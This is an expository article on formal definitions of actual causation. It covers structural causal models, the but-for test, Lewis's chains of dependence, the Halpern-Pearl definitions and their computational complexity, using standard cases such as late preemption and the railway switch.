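# Defining Actual Causation: Formal Accounts and the Proposal to Ground Them in Action-Guiding Explanations

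## What is actual causation, and why is it hard to define?

Actual causation, which some philosophers call token causation, is the causal relation between particular events that happened. Someone who says that Suzy's throw broke the bottle is claiming that one particular throw caused one particular breakage. By contrast, "throwing stones breaks bottles" is a claim about what events of one type tend to do, and it stays true even if a cat knocked this particular bottle off the wall. Similarly, a trial can show that aspirin relieves headaches on average and still leave open whether one patient's tablet made one headache disappear. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) introduces the concept with the aspirin example.

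People usually make claims of actual causation in hindsight. Nobody can be sure beforehand that Suzy will throw a stone or hit anything with it, but once the glass has shattered, it is fairly easy to judge that her throw broke it. Hitchcock (2021) points out in *Pearl on Actual Causation* that such judgments matter for moral responsibility and legal liability, since Suzy's parents will have to pay for the damage. Courts also face harder cases. Suppose two fires advance on a house, and fire A burns it down shortly before fire B arrives. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2008) take this case from the legal scholar Richard Wright. They expect many juries to hold fire A the actual cause of the damage, even though fire B would have destroyed the house anyway.

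A general causal claim can mean different things about particular events. David Lewis noticed that "C-events cause E-events" has at least three readings: some C-event causes some E-event, every E-event has a C-event among its causes, or every C-event causes some E-event. In *Causation* (1973), he therefore analysed only particular cases. He asked what makes an event one of the causes of another, and set aside why people single out one event as "the" cause, for example because it is abnormal or because somebody could have controlled it. Most of the later literature has kept to the first question.

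Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, lists ten ideas that ordinary thought ties to causation, including that effects depend on their causes, that a cause can serve as a means of making its effect happen, and that agents are responsible for what they cause. Much of the difficulty in defining actual causation comes from simple stories in which these ideas conflict, such as those where an agent plainly caused an outcome that would have happened without that agent. A notation helps show exactly where the ideas conflict.

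### Causal models

Most recent definitions use a form of causal model that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. A causal model consists of variables and equations. Each variable stands for something that could have gone more than one way. In the simplest case it has two values, 1 if an event occurs and 0 if it does not, but it can have more (no fire, a fire in May, a fire in June). Some variables describe background conditions, and their values, which the model takes as given, make up the context. Every other variable has exactly one equation, which determines its value from the values of other variables.

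Take a story in which Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and nobody else is about. Let U be a background variable for whether Suzy is in the mood to throw. Let ST stand for "Suzy throws", SH for "Suzy's rock hits the bottle" and BS for "the bottle shatters". The equations are:

- ST = U
- SH = ST
- BS = SH

In the context U = 1, the first equation gives ST = 1, the next gives SH = 1, and the last gives BS = 1, so Suzy throws, the rock hits, and the bottle shatters. Solving the equations in this order, starting from the context, always produces exactly one solution if they contain no loops. The literature mostly uses models without loops.

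The equals sign here works like an assignment in a computer program rather than an equality in algebra. BS = SH means that the bottle's state depends on the rock's, not the reverse. This direction matters under an intervention, which sets a variable from outside by replacing its equation with a chosen value and leaving all the other equations unchanged. The expression [X←x]Y=y means that Y would have the value y if an intervention set X to x.

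If something swats the rock out of the air, SH is set to 0, and the equation SH = 0 replaces SH = ST. Suzy has still thrown, because ST = U is unchanged and U is still 1. The bottle stays whole, because BS = SH still holds. In the notation, [SH←0]BS=0 and [SH←0]ST=1 are both true. An intervention changes what lies downstream of it and nothing upstream, so philosophers say that such counterfactuals do not backtrack. If they did, one could reason from the missing hit back to a missing throw, and the hit would look like a cause of the throw.

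Using causal models to define causation may seem circular, since the equations already contain causal information. Halpern and Pearl reply that they do not aim to reduce causation to something noncausal. A model holds general knowledge, for instance that lightning and lit matches can both start forest fires, and the definition uses that knowledge to answer questions about single events, such as whether arson caused the fire of June 10, 2000. The definition is needed because a person can have all the equations, and can compute from them what would have happened under any intervention, but still have no rule for identifying the actual causes. For this reason, Hitchcock describes actual causation as an overlay on a more basic causal skeleton.

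### The but-for test

The oldest candidate for such a rule comes from the common law, where lawyers ask whether the harm would have occurred but for the defendant's act. David Hume wrote something similar in the eighteenth century: "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". In a causal model the test has two parts. X = x is a but-for cause of Y = y in a given context if

1. X = x and Y = y are the values that the variables actually take in that context, and
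2. X has some other value x′ such that [X←x′]Y≠y.

An outcome that passes this test counterfactually depends on the candidate cause. When Suzy throws alone, ST and BS are both 1 and [ST←0]BS=0, so her throw is a but-for cause of the bottle shattering.

Legal scholars have known since at least 1925 that the test does not work in every case. Four stories, which recur throughout the literature in many versions, show how it fails.

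The backup assassin example comes from Hitchcock (2001), *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*. A supervisor stands by to shoot the victim if a trainee assassin loses his nerve. The trainee shoots, and the victim dies. Let T stand for "the trainee shoots", S for "the supervisor shoots" and D for "the victim dies".

In an example of *late preemption*, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first, so Billy's flies through the place where the bottle used to be. BT stands for "Billy throws" and BH for "Billy's rock hits the intact bottle". The other variables have the same meanings as before.

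In the *two gunmen* case, two people shoot a victim at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have been fatal. G1 and G2 stand for the two shots, and D again stands for the death.

In the railway switch example, devised by the philosopher Ned Hall, an engineer flips a switch, and an approaching train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives just as it would have otherwise. SW stands for flipping the switch, RT and LT for the train taking the right and left tracks, and A for its arrival.

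| Case | Equations | What happened | Without the candidate cause | Common judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup assassin | S = not T; D = T or S | T=1, S=0, D=1 | [T←0]D=1 | The trainee's shot is a cause |
| Late preemption | SH = ST; BH = BT and not SH; BS = SH or BH | ST=1, BT=1, SH=1, BH=0, BS=1 | [ST←0]BS=1; [BT←0]BS=1 | Suzy's throw is a cause, Billy's is not |
| Two gunmen | D = G1 or G2 | G1=1, G2=1, D=1 | [G1←0]D=1; [G2←0]D=1 | Both shots are causes |
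| Railway switch | RT = SW; LT = not SW; A = RT or LT | SW=1, RT=1, LT=0, A=1 | [SW←0]A=1 | Flipping the switch is not a cause |

The context fixes T, ST, BT, G1, G2 and SW, all at 1.

If the trainee does not shoot, the supervisor does (S = not T), and the victim dies anyway. The death therefore does not depend on the trainee's shot, so by the but-for test the trainee did not cause it. But nobody else shot, so the test implies that no shooting caused the death, even though the victim died of a bullet wound.

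In late preemption, if Suzy doesn't throw, her rock doesn't hit the bottle (SH = 0), but Billy's does (BH = 1), and the bottle still shatters. If Billy doesn't throw, Suzy's rock shatters the bottle as before. The but-for test therefore counts neither throw as a cause, which is correct for Billy's throw but wrong for Suzy's. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, use this case to explain why definitions need more than the but-for test.

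The gunmen are an instance of symmetric overdetermination, in which two events each suffice for the outcome and both run to completion. The victim would have lived if both gunmen had held their fire, since [G1←0, G2←0]D=0, but would still have died if only one had, so neither shot passes the test on its own. Most people still judge each shot to be a cause, although some would prefer to call them parts of one joint cause. Neither shot preempted the other, so an account of preemption does not automatically cover the case.

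In the railway switch example, the test implies that flipping the switch sends the train down one track rather than the other but does not cause it to arrive. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (Beckers 2026) reports that a majority share this judgment about the story, though philosophers disagree about whether these equations represent it properly. The example limits how the test can be repaired, because a looser test that counts the trainee, Suzy and the gunmen as causes may well count the engineer too.

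The choice of variables also matters. One could describe Suzy and Billy with only three variables and write BS = ST or BT. That equation gets every actual value right, but it has exactly the same form as the two-gunmen case, so no rule based only on the equations could distinguish Suzy's role from Billy's. The variables SH and BH record that her rock hit and his did not. Halpern and Pearl conclude more generally that if one event caused the outcome and preempted another, the model must contain some variable whose value would differ had the other event been the cause. In a murder trial, this might be the side on which the bullet entered.

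### Lewis's chains of dependence

Lewis worked before philosophers had adopted causal models, and he explained counterfactuals by comparing possible worlds. Roughly, "if c had not occurred, e would not have occurred" is true when e is also absent from the worlds without c that most resemble ours. He turned to counterfactuals because he had lost hope in the then-dominant regularity theories. On those theories, roughly, a cause is a member of a minimal set of actual conditions that, given the laws of nature, suffices for the effect. Lewis thought these theories had trouble distinguishing an event's causes from its effects, from side effects of those causes, and from preempted backups.

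Lewis accepted half of the but-for test, that an event is a cause of any distinct event that would not have occurred without it. But he denied that every cause passes the test, because causation, he wrote, "must always be transitive": if c causes d and d causes e, then c causes e. Since counterfactual dependence is not always transitive, he defined one event as a cause of another if a finite sequence of actual events leads from the first to the second and each event after the first depends counterfactually on the one just before it. Hitchcock, noting the anachronism, restates this definition in terms of causal models. X = x causes Z = z if a sequence of variables runs from X to Z and the actual value of each is a but-for cause of the actual value of the next.

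Adding the bullet to the model creates a chain of dependence from the trainee's shot to the death. Let B represent whether a bullet is in flight between the trainee and the victim. The equations become B = T, S = not T, and D = B or S. The bullet depends on the shot, since [T←0]B=0. If we remove the bullet but leave the shot unchanged, T is still 1, so the supervisor still does not shoot. B and S are then both 0, so D is 0, which means the death depends on the bullet. Since the death depends on the bullet and the bullet depends on the shot, the trainee's shot caused the death on Lewis's definition, even though the death would have occurred without it.

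The argument depends on the rule against backtracking. Under that rule, if the bullet had not been in the air, the trainee would still have shot, and the shot would somehow have failed to put a bullet there. Without the rule, one could reason that the trainee could not have fired, so the supervisor would have, and the victim would have died anyway. Hitchcock finds it odd to have to imagine a bullet that vanishes halfway, but the reasoning is sound on Lewis's terms. The result also depends heavily on the choice of variables. In the model without B, the only intermediate step is the supervisor's not shooting. The death does not depend on that step, because the trainee's shot would have killed the victim even if the supervisor had also fired, so that model contains no chain of dependence from the trainee's shot to the death.

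In Suzy's case, however, no chain of dependence connects her throw to the shattering. The obvious candidate runs from ST through SH to BS. Its first link holds, since her rock's hitting depends on her throwing, as before. The second link fails. If SH is set to 0 and both throws are left unchanged, the equation BH = (BT and not SH) gives BH = 1, so Billy's rock hits and the bottle still shatters. A chain through BH fails as well. Billy's miss depends on Suzy's hit, but the shattering does not depend on Billy's miss, because with SH still at 1 the bottle shatters whatever the value of BH.

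Suzy's case differs from the trainee's in timing. The trainee's shot had shut down the backup before the bullet was in flight, so removing the bullet would not have brought the supervisor in. Billy's throw, by contrast, is still under way when Suzy's rock strikes. Finer variables do not help: Halpern and Pearl model the story with separate variables for whether the bottle is hit and whether it is shattered at successive moments, and still find no chain of dependence from Suzy's throw to the final state of the bottle.

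Lewis revised the theory more than once. In a version from 2000, he counted Suzy's throw as a cause because small changes in when or how she threw would have changed when or how the bottle broke. Halpern and Pearl argue that whether an event hastened or delayed the outcome cannot be the basic test of causation. In their example, Joe could not drink his favourite chocolate cocktail from the broken bottle on Tuesday night. They count Suzy's throw as a cause of this too, although Joe would have missed the drink in the same way and at the same time if only Billy had thrown.

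Chains of dependence don't solve the case of the two gunmen. Even with a variable for each bullet in flight, the victim still dies if one bullet is removed, because the other kills him. Lewis did not consider this a failure, because he lacked "firm naive opinions" about such cases and thought them useless as tests. His position is defensible for someone who shares his uncertainty, but it has little appeal for those who find it obvious that each gunman helped to kill the victim.

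### The price of transitivity

Treating chains of dependence as causation also produces counterintuitive causes. In an example from Hitchcock, Suzy throws a rock at a window, and Billy blocks it to protect the window. Let ST stand for Suzy's throw, BB for Billy's block and WB for the window's breaking, with BB = ST and WB = ST and not BB. Billy would not have blocked the rock if Suzy had not thrown it, and once she had thrown it, the window would have broken if he had not blocked it. Lewis's definition therefore makes Suzy's throw a cause of the window's remaining intact. By the same reasoning, if a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it and ducks, the boulder's fall is a cause of the hiker's survival. If a dog bites a terrorist's right hand and the terrorist presses the detonator with the left instead, the bite is a cause of the explosion.

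A defender of transitivity can accept these results and say that common sense is mistaken. Hitchcock responds by comparing how hard the chains are to see. To find the chain in the assassin's case, one has to think of an event that the story never mentions and imagine that it didn't happen even though the shot was fired. Yet everyone sees at once that the trainee killed the victim. The hiker's chain is easy to see, because the story mentions the ducking, but people still see no causation. If people judged causes by tracking chains of dependence, one would expect them to see causation more readily in the hiker's case. This seems a strong reason to think that the chain gives the right answer about the trainee for the wrong reason.

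In the railway switch example, whether the train takes the right-hand track depends on the flip. The arrival depends on the train taking that track, because [RT←0] leaves SW at 1 and LT at 0, which gives A = 0 and a train on neither track. So the chain rule counts the flip as a cause of the arrival. The equations that let the rule count the trainee as a cause were B = T, S = not T, D = B or S. Replacing T with SW, B with RT, S with LT and D with A turns them into the equations of the switch. Any definition that uses only the equations and the actual values must therefore treat the two stories alike, as long as these models represent them. One way to treat them differently is to change a model. The backup assassin is a case of early preemption, and Beckers gives the standard form of early preemption with an extra variable for the supervisor's intention to shoot if the trainee does not. The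 switch has no counterpart to that variable.

### Repair, or a different start

One response to these problems keeps counterfactual dependence central but tests for it under particular conditions. Suzy's throw makes no difference to whether the bottle breaks, because Billy's rock would have broken it anyway. If we ignore Billy's rock, whether the bottle breaks depends on Suzy's throw again. The best-known definitions do this by holding some variables fixed while varying the candidate cause. Halpern and Pearl propose to judge such definitions by their intuitive appeal and by how well they handle examples. No definition has yet won general acceptance by that standard. Hitchcock suspects that actual causation may be like justice, a concept with several sides, perhaps partly subjective, that no definition captures exactly.

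Beckers thinks the debate has produced many technical answers about what it means to ignore a backup, but has mostly skipped the question of why anyone should care what would have happened without the backup, given that it was there. If people had no use for the answer, it would matter little which definition best matched their judgments about rocks and trains. Beckers would therefore first ask what people use the concept of actual causation for and define it accordingly. In 2022 he proposed that an actual cause is part of an action-guiding explanation, which lets an agent correctly predict what an action would bring about. The main issue in what follows is whether a definition of actual causation should repair counterfactual dependence or start from what causal explanations let people do.

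## How do the Halpern-Pearl definitions work?

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published the best-known definitions that hold variables fixed, one in 2001 and another in 2005, and Halpern published a third in 2015. The versions differ mainly in which values the fixed variables may take. A closely related idea in Hitchcock's 2001 paper is easier to grasp and makes a good starting point.

### Active routes

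When Lewis imagined that an event had not happened, he let all its effects change too. Hitchcock also used counterfactuals that remove an event but hold one of its effects fixed. In the backup assassin case, for example, the victim would have lived if the trainee had not shot and the supervisor had still not shot either. This is plainly true, and we can see it without imagining a bullet that vanishes halfway.

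Hitchcock built a definition on this by separating the routes along which one variable can influence another. A route is a sequence of variables from X to Z in which each variable appears in the equation for the next. With S = not T and D = T or S, one route goes directly from the trainee's shot (T) to the death (D), and another goes through the supervisor's shot (S). To test a route, one holds the variables that lie only on other routes from X to Z at their actual values, changes X, and checks whether Z changes. If it does, the route is active. On this proposal, one event causes another if an active route connects them in an appropriate model.

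Testing the direct route means holding S fixed at its actual value, 0. Since [T←0, S←0]D=0, the route is active and the trainee's shot caused the death. The shot killed the victim, but it also stopped the supervisor from doing so. Holding S at 0 removes this second effect.

The test also avoids one of the odd results of Lewis's chains, that Suzy's throw causes the window to stay intact when Billy blocks her rock. The equations here are BB = ST and WB = (ST and not BB). On the direct route from ST to WB, we hold BB at its actual value of 1, and the window stays intact whether or not Suzy throws. On the route through BB, there is nothing to hold fixed, and the window still stays intact either way. Neither route is active, so Suzy's throw did not cause the window to stay intact.

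The case of the two gunmen is harder because the first shot has only one route to the death, and the victim dies whatever the first gunman does. Hitchcock therefore offered a weaker test, which also allows variables off the route to be set to values they did not actually have, provided that every later variable on the route, including the outcome, keeps its actual value. The test permits setting the second shot to 0 because the victim still dies when the first gunman shoots. With the second shot set to 0, the death depends on the first shot. Hitchcock granted that the weaker test is less intuitive and less well motivated.

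Testing one route at a time causes another problem. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, describes a model with B = A, C = A and D = B or C. For example, A could be a generator that powers two lamps, B and C, either of which is enough to light the room, D. Without the generator the room would be dark, so the generator passes even the but-for test. But to test the route through one lamp, one must keep the other lamp on, and then the room stays lit whatever the generator does, so neither route is active. The Halpern-Pearl definitions avoid this problem by dropping the requirement of an active route and letting one hold any set of variables fixed, including the empty set.

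### Three conditions, with three versions of the second

The definitions allow a cause to be a single event or a combination of events, so let X stand for one or more variables and x for their actual values. In a given model and context, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if

1. X = x and the outcome both occur,
2. the outcome depends on X = x under some permitted contingency, and
3. no smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

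The third condition excludes irrelevant additions. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. The second condition contains most of the definition's substance, and Halpern and Pearl repeatedly revised it. A contingency sets some group of variables, W, to particular values w. Those variables and values, together with the alternative value x′ for which the outcome does not occur, form a witness to the causal claim.

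Halpern and Pearl explain contingencies with the two fires. Suppose that firefighters had arrived after fire A reached the house but before fire B did. Under that contingency, the damage depends on fire A. But the damage also depends on fire B under the contingency that nobody started fire A. Halpern and Pearl wanted to admit only contingencies that don't interfere with the active causal process, and the versions of the second condition are attempts to specify which ones those are.

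**The original definition (2001).** Divide the model's variables, apart from the background ones, into two groups, Z and W, with X in Z. Informally, Z contains the process that leads from the cause to the outcome, and W contains everything off to the side. The witness may set W to any values w, actual or not, as long as

- (a) [X←x′, W←w] makes the outcome false, and
- (b) [X←x, W←w, Z′←z*] leaves the outcome true for every subset Z′ of Z, where z* are the actual values of those variables.

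Clause (a) is the but-for test under the contingency. Clause (b) checks the contingency itself. With the cause in place, the outcome must still occur, no matter which variables in the process one resets to their actual values.

The **updated definition (2005)** keeps clause (a) but requires clause (b) to hold for every subset W′ of W as well, so that [X←x, W′←w, Z′←z*] leaves the outcome true. The outcome must still occur even when only part of the contingency is imposed.

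The **modified definition (2015)** requires a set W and a value x′ such that [X←x′, W←w*] makes the outcome false. The variables in W can only be held at their actual values, w*. Clause (b) is no longer necessary because, as long as X also keeps its actual value, setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing.

If W is empty, each version reduces to the but-for test, so any single event that passes that test is a cause under all three. Halpern also proves that the modified definition is the strictest, in the sense that any event that is part of a cause under it is a cause by itself under the other two.

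### Suzy and Billy

In the late preemption story, the equations are SH = ST, BH = BT and not SH, and BS = SH or BH. Under the modified definition, Suzy's throw is a cause.

1. Suzy threw and the bottle shattered, so the first condition holds.
2. Hold BH at its actual value, 0.
3. Set ST to 0. Then SH = 0, since Suzy's rock cannot hit if she does not throw it.
4. Billy still throws, and the equation for BH would now give 1. But the intervention has replaced that equation, so BH remains 0.
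5. With SH and BH both at 0, BS = 0 and the bottle survives.

The outcome therefore depends on Suzy's throw while BH stays at 0, and a single event has no smaller part, so the third condition holds too. Step 4 is peculiar because a well-aimed rock misses a bottle standing in its path. Halpern defends it by noting that someone who says Suzy broke the bottle will mention that her rock hit it and Billy's didn't, which is the fact the witness uses.

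There is no witness for Billy's throw. The bottle survives only if SH and BH are both 0. Setting BT to 0 leaves SH at 1, and holding SH fixed at its actual value also keeps it at 1. A witness would have to change what Suzy did, which the modified definition forbids. Billy's throw can't be part of a larger cause either. Any combination of earlier events that could save the bottle would have to include Suzy's throw or Suzy's hit, and each of those is already a cause by itself, so the third condition excludes the combination.

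The two older definitions allow a witness to change what Suzy did, so they need clause (b) to rule out Billy's throw as a cause. Suppose the witness sets ST to 0. The bottle then shatters if Billy throws and survives if he doesn't, so clause (a) holds. Clause (b) requires the bottle to shatter when Billy throws, Suzy doesn't, and BH is restored to its actual value of 0. It doesn't shatter, because nothing hits it. Every other witness fails in the same way. A witness for Billy must make SH 0, or the bottle breaks regardless, and must leave BH free to vary, or his throw makes no difference. But if it does both, the bottle always survives when BH is restored to 0.

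### The two gunmen

If D = G1 or G2 and both gunmen fire, each shot is a cause under the original and updated definitions. For the first shot, the witness sets G2 to 0. The victim then lives if the first gunman holds his fire and dies if he shoots, so clauses (a) and (b) both hold. The same argument applies to the second shot with the roles reversed.

The modified definition rules out this witness because the second gunman did shoot. If we hold G2 at 1, the victim dies whatever the first gunman does, so neither shot alone is a cause. The pair is a cause because setting both variables to 0 prevents the death ([G1←0, G2←0]D=0), while setting only one to 0 does not. Each shot is therefore part of a cause, and Halpern thinks that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in this sense. He sees merit in both treatments. The older definitions agree with the common view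 that each gunman caused the death, while the modified one distinguishes this case from one in which both bullets are necessary to kill, where each shot would be a full cause.

The difference between a cause and a part of one can also disappear if the model includes more detail. Suppose we add variables for whether only the first bullet strikes the victim, only the second does, or both do, and let the death depend on these. Both bullets struck, so the two single-bullet variables are 0. If we hold them at 0 and set G1 to 0, the victim lives, so the first shot becomes a full cause. The same argument makes the second shot a full cause. Halpern considers this reasonable because without the first shot the victim would still have died, but in a different way, and someone who includes these variables presumably cares how the victim died.

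He also accepts a more surprising result. Suppose the model adds only one variable, O2, for the second bullet striking alone, with O2 = G2 and not G1, and D = G1 or O2. These equations have the same form as those for the two rocks, with the first gunman in Suzy's place. All three definitions now count the first shot as a cause and the second as not even part of one. Halpern's reason is that this model records how the victim died only as far as the first shot is concerned. The second gunman's lawyer would have good reason to prefer this model, although nothing about the shooting has changed. Halpern and Pearl had already embraced this kind of dependence on the model. They think the disagreement should be about which model better represents the situation, and they note that lawyers have such debates all the time. That is a fair description of courts, but it means that the definition settles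 a dispute only after the parties have agreed on the variables.

### The loader

An example by Mark Hopkins and Pearl prompted the 2005 change. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots it, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. In fact, A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C loads and shoots his own. If A, B and C also stand for these three possible actions and D stands for the prisoner's death, then D = (A and B) or C, with A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1. Clearly C killed the prisoner, and A's loading of B's gun was not a cause because nobody fired it.

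The original definition nonetheless counts A's loading of the gun as a cause. One witness sets B to 1 and C to 0, so that B shoots and C doesn't. Under this contingency the prisoner dies if A loads the gun and lives if A does not, which satisfies both clauses. But this witness replaces C's shot, which killed the prisoner, with a shot by B that never took place, and A's loading matters only to B's shot.

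The updated definition rules out the substitution by also testing parts of the contingency separately. If only the change to C is made, then A = 1, C = 0, and B keeps its actual value of 0. Nobody shoots and the prisoner lives, so clause (b) fails. The modified definition gives the same result more directly. C's shot actually occurred, so a witness cannot remove it, and with C = 1 the prisoner dies whether or not A loads the gun. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, mention that the updated clause also gives more intuitive results in program verification, where engineers want to know which part of the code caused a program to violate its specification.

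Hitchcock doubted in 2021 that the example required a new definition. He regards it as a case of preemption with a variable missing, like the rocks example without SH and BH. The missing variable can be F, for B's gun firing, with F = A and B, and D = F or C. The original clause (b) then lets us reset F to its actual value of 0. With C also at 0, the prisoner lives, so the loading no longer counts as a cause. Since either a better definition or a better model corrects the verdict, we can't tell from the example alone which was at fault.

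The updated definition still had problems because witnesses could use values that variables never actually took. Halpern reports an example from Jonathan Livengood in which candidate P beats candidate Q by 17 votes to 2. On the original and updated definitions, those who voted for P caused the victory and those who voted for Q did not. But if a third candidate, R, is on the ballot and gets no votes, the two people who voted for Q also become causes of P's victory. The witness moves eight of P's votes to R, leaving P with 9, Q with 2 and R with 8. If one of Q's voters also switched to R, P and R would tie at 9, so under this contingency P's victory depends on that person's vote for Q. The modified definition rules out this witness because the eight people actually voted for P.

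The modified definition's stricter rule is not always a clear improvement. In another of Halpern's examples, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, a second dumps 60, and 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. Under the older definitions, whether the second company is a cause depends on how much the first could have dumped. The second is not a cause if the first could only have dumped 0 or 100 kilograms, but it is if the first could also have dumped 50. Under the modified definition, only the first company is a cause. This removes the odd dependence on amounts nobody dumped, but Halpern points out that the law would typically treat the second company as a contributing cause.

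### The railway switch, and variables that bring causes back

If the model of the railway switch has a variable for each track, all three versions count flipping the switch as a cause of the train's arrival, contrary to the common answer. With RT = SW, LT = not SW and A = RT or LT, holding LT at its actual value of 0 and setting SW to 0 leaves the train on neither track, so it doesn't arrive. Even the strictest definition permits this witness, because LT keeps its actual value. Halpern would exclude it by adding a normality ordering, because a train that goes down neither track is less normal than what happened. If the model instead has a single two-valued variable for which track the train takes, the flip is not a cause under any of the three definitions.

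| Case | Active route | Original (2001) | Updated (2005) | Modified (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee's shot | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Suzy's throw | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Billy's throw | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Each gunman's shot | Not a cause | Cause | Cause | Part of a cause |
| Loading the unfired gun | Not a cause | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
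| Flipping the switch (a variable for each track) | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |

Billy's block becomes a problem again in a more detailed model. This model adds a variable SF for Suzy's rock flying towards the window at a point too late for Billy to react, with SF = ST and WB = SF and not BB. If SF is held at its actual value of 1 and ST is set to 0, Billy sees no throw and doesn't block, but the rock is in the air and the window breaks. So Suzy's throw counts as a cause of the window staying intact. Discussing the hiker and the boulder in 2001, Hitchcock argued that a model should leave out such a variable, because nobody takes seriously the possibility of a boulder in mid-air that never fell. In 2005 Halpern and Pearl allowed a model to declare certain combinations of values impermissible. Both answers add something to the equations, so the equations and actual values are not enough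 to identify the causes.

### How hard causes are to compute

Deciding whether something is an actual cause requires searching through possible witnesses, whose number grows exponentially with the number of variables. Complexity theory sorts such problems into classes. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly, and in co-NP if every "no" answer does. Σ₂ᴾ is one level above NP and contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every possible response?" A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class.

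| Version | Is this single event a cause? | Is this combination of events a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | NP-complete if all variables have two values; Σ₂ᴾ-complete in general | The same, since causes are always single events |
| Updated | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| Modified | NP-complete | D₁ᴾ-complete |

Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz proved the results for the original definition, Aleksandrowicz and colleagues for the updated one, and Halpern for the modified one. The modified definition is easier because a proposed witness can be checked quickly, as NP requires. Given the variables to hold fixed and the alternative value, a computer solves the equations once and checks whether the outcome disappears. With the older definitions, a proposed witness must also satisfy clause (b) for every subset of the relevant variables, and this requirement is in general what raises the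 complexity to the second level.

When the candidate cause is a combination, one must also confirm that no smaller part of it would qualify. Under the modified definition, this check is a co-NP question. The class D₁ᴾ contains problems that join one question in NP to one in co-NP, and D₂ᴾ is its counterpart one level up in the polynomial hierarchy. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues introduced D₂ᴾ for this purpose and, as far as they knew, found the first natural problem complete for it.

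### Is holding variables fixed ad hoc?

The definitions get Suzy's case right by holding fixed the fact that Billy misses. Halpern and Pass concede that this looks somewhat ad hoc at first, and they begin their general justification for it with a loan example. Suppose that an applicant's gender affects the bank's decision in two ways, through salary and through how reliable the bank thinks the applicant is. Someone who thinks the bank may legitimately consider salary but not perceived reliability might want to know how gender affects the decision through salary alone. They can find out by holding perceived reliability at its actual value and changing gender.

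This shows that the operation has a use outside puzzles about rocks, but it gives less support to the definition. The person asking about the loan chooses a path beforehand for a reason, whereas the definition requires only that some set of variables, among all possible sets, would reveal a dependence, even if nobody has any reason to care about that set. Beckers's question about why the backup should be ignored applies here too.

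Halpern and Pass also offer a more general argument. They strip the modified definition of its equations and keep what they take to be its core. A is an actual cause of B if

- A and B are both true,
- there is a true statement C such that, if A were false and C still true, B would be false, and
- no statement strictly weaker than A would serve as well.

On this account, a cause is a but-for cause given C. In Suzy's case, C is the statement that Billy's rock does not hit. The definition needs only some way of evaluating counterfactuals, so it also works with Lewis's possible worlds. It can also handle causes that the causal-model version cannot express, such as disjunctions and beliefs. In causal models, the new definition agrees exactly with the modified one if C must be a conjunction of statements that variables have particular values. Halpern and Pass prove a similar result for possible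 worlds that mirror a causal model, if C may also include a narrow class of disjunctions.

Without the restriction on C, any true statement A would pass the second condition for any true statement B, however irrelevant A is to B. Let C be "A or not B", which is true because A is. If A were false and C still true, B would have to be false. Halpern and Pass therefore have the user of the definition supply the set of permitted statements. A critic could say that this moves the ad hoc element from freezing variables to choosing what one may freeze.

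That choice affects which events count as causes. Suppose Bob is in a room with a ticking bomb, which he could defuse by entering a secret 100-digit code. He runs away and the bomb explodes. Under the modified definition, his running away is a cause of the explosion, because the definition requires only that some alternative would have prevented it, and entering the right code is an alternative. With possible worlds and no disjunctions in C, the answer depends on what Bob would have entered if he had stayed, so running away is a cause if he knew the code but not otherwise. Halpern and Pass find this more reasonable for a 100-digit code, but they think the modified definition arguably gives the better answer for a one-digit code.

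The general version also permits backtracking. Suppose that in the closest world where Billy does not throw, neither child was in the mood to throw. Then the bottle would have survived without Billy's throw, so his throw counts as a cause. Adding the actual context to C restores the usual verdict that it is not a cause. Someone who finds backtracking natural in other cases may welcome the option, but it means that the general definition does not by itself rule out Billy's throw as a cause.

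### Finding the causes in larger models

Some purposes require more than a yes or no about one candidate cause. If Mr G beats Mr B by 11 votes to 0, each of his voters is a cause of the victory on the original and updated definitions, just as in a 6–5 vote. Hana Chockler and Halpern distinguished such cases by a degree of responsibility, 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of changes needed to make the candidate cause decisive. In the 6–5 vote no change is needed, so each of the winner's voters has responsibility 1. In the 11–0 vote five others would have to switch, so each has responsibility 1/6. Calculating such scores often requires a list of all the causes of an outcome, and until recently no algorithm could guarantee a complete list.

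*Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) provides such an algorithm for the modified definition. The algorithm starts from the absence of the outcome and works backwards through the equations, recording every combination of values that would produce that absence. It then builds sets of variables to intervene on, starting with the outcome and repeatedly either keeping a variable or replacing it with the variables in its equation. It splits each set into a candidate cause and a group to hold fixed, and checks whether any recorded combination fits the actual context and that group's actual values. Finally, it discards every candidate that contains a smaller successful one. Woydt and colleagues prove that this procedure finds all the actual causes and nothing else. For the shattered bottle, it returns Suzy's throw and Suzy's hit.

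The guarantee requires a lot of computation. Each variable upstream of the outcome can belong to the candidate cause, to the fixed group or to neither, so with *a* such variables the worst case takes on the order of 3ᵃ look-ups, or nearly 4.8 million for 14 variables. Woydt and colleagues tested the algorithm on 390 random models with 3 to 15 two-valued variables, and it finished all of them on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory. In the models with at least 10 variables, shortcuts removed between 73% and over 97% of the sets on average, depending on how densely the variables were connected. The algorithm was typically more than ten times as fast as a brute-force search, though slower than methods that look for a single cause. It ran out of memory at 16 variables, and since each extra two-valued variable doubles the number of combinations, adding memory would allow only slightly larger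 models. The algorithm can therefore handle philosophers' examples, such as the five-variable rock-throwing model, but not a model of a large software system.

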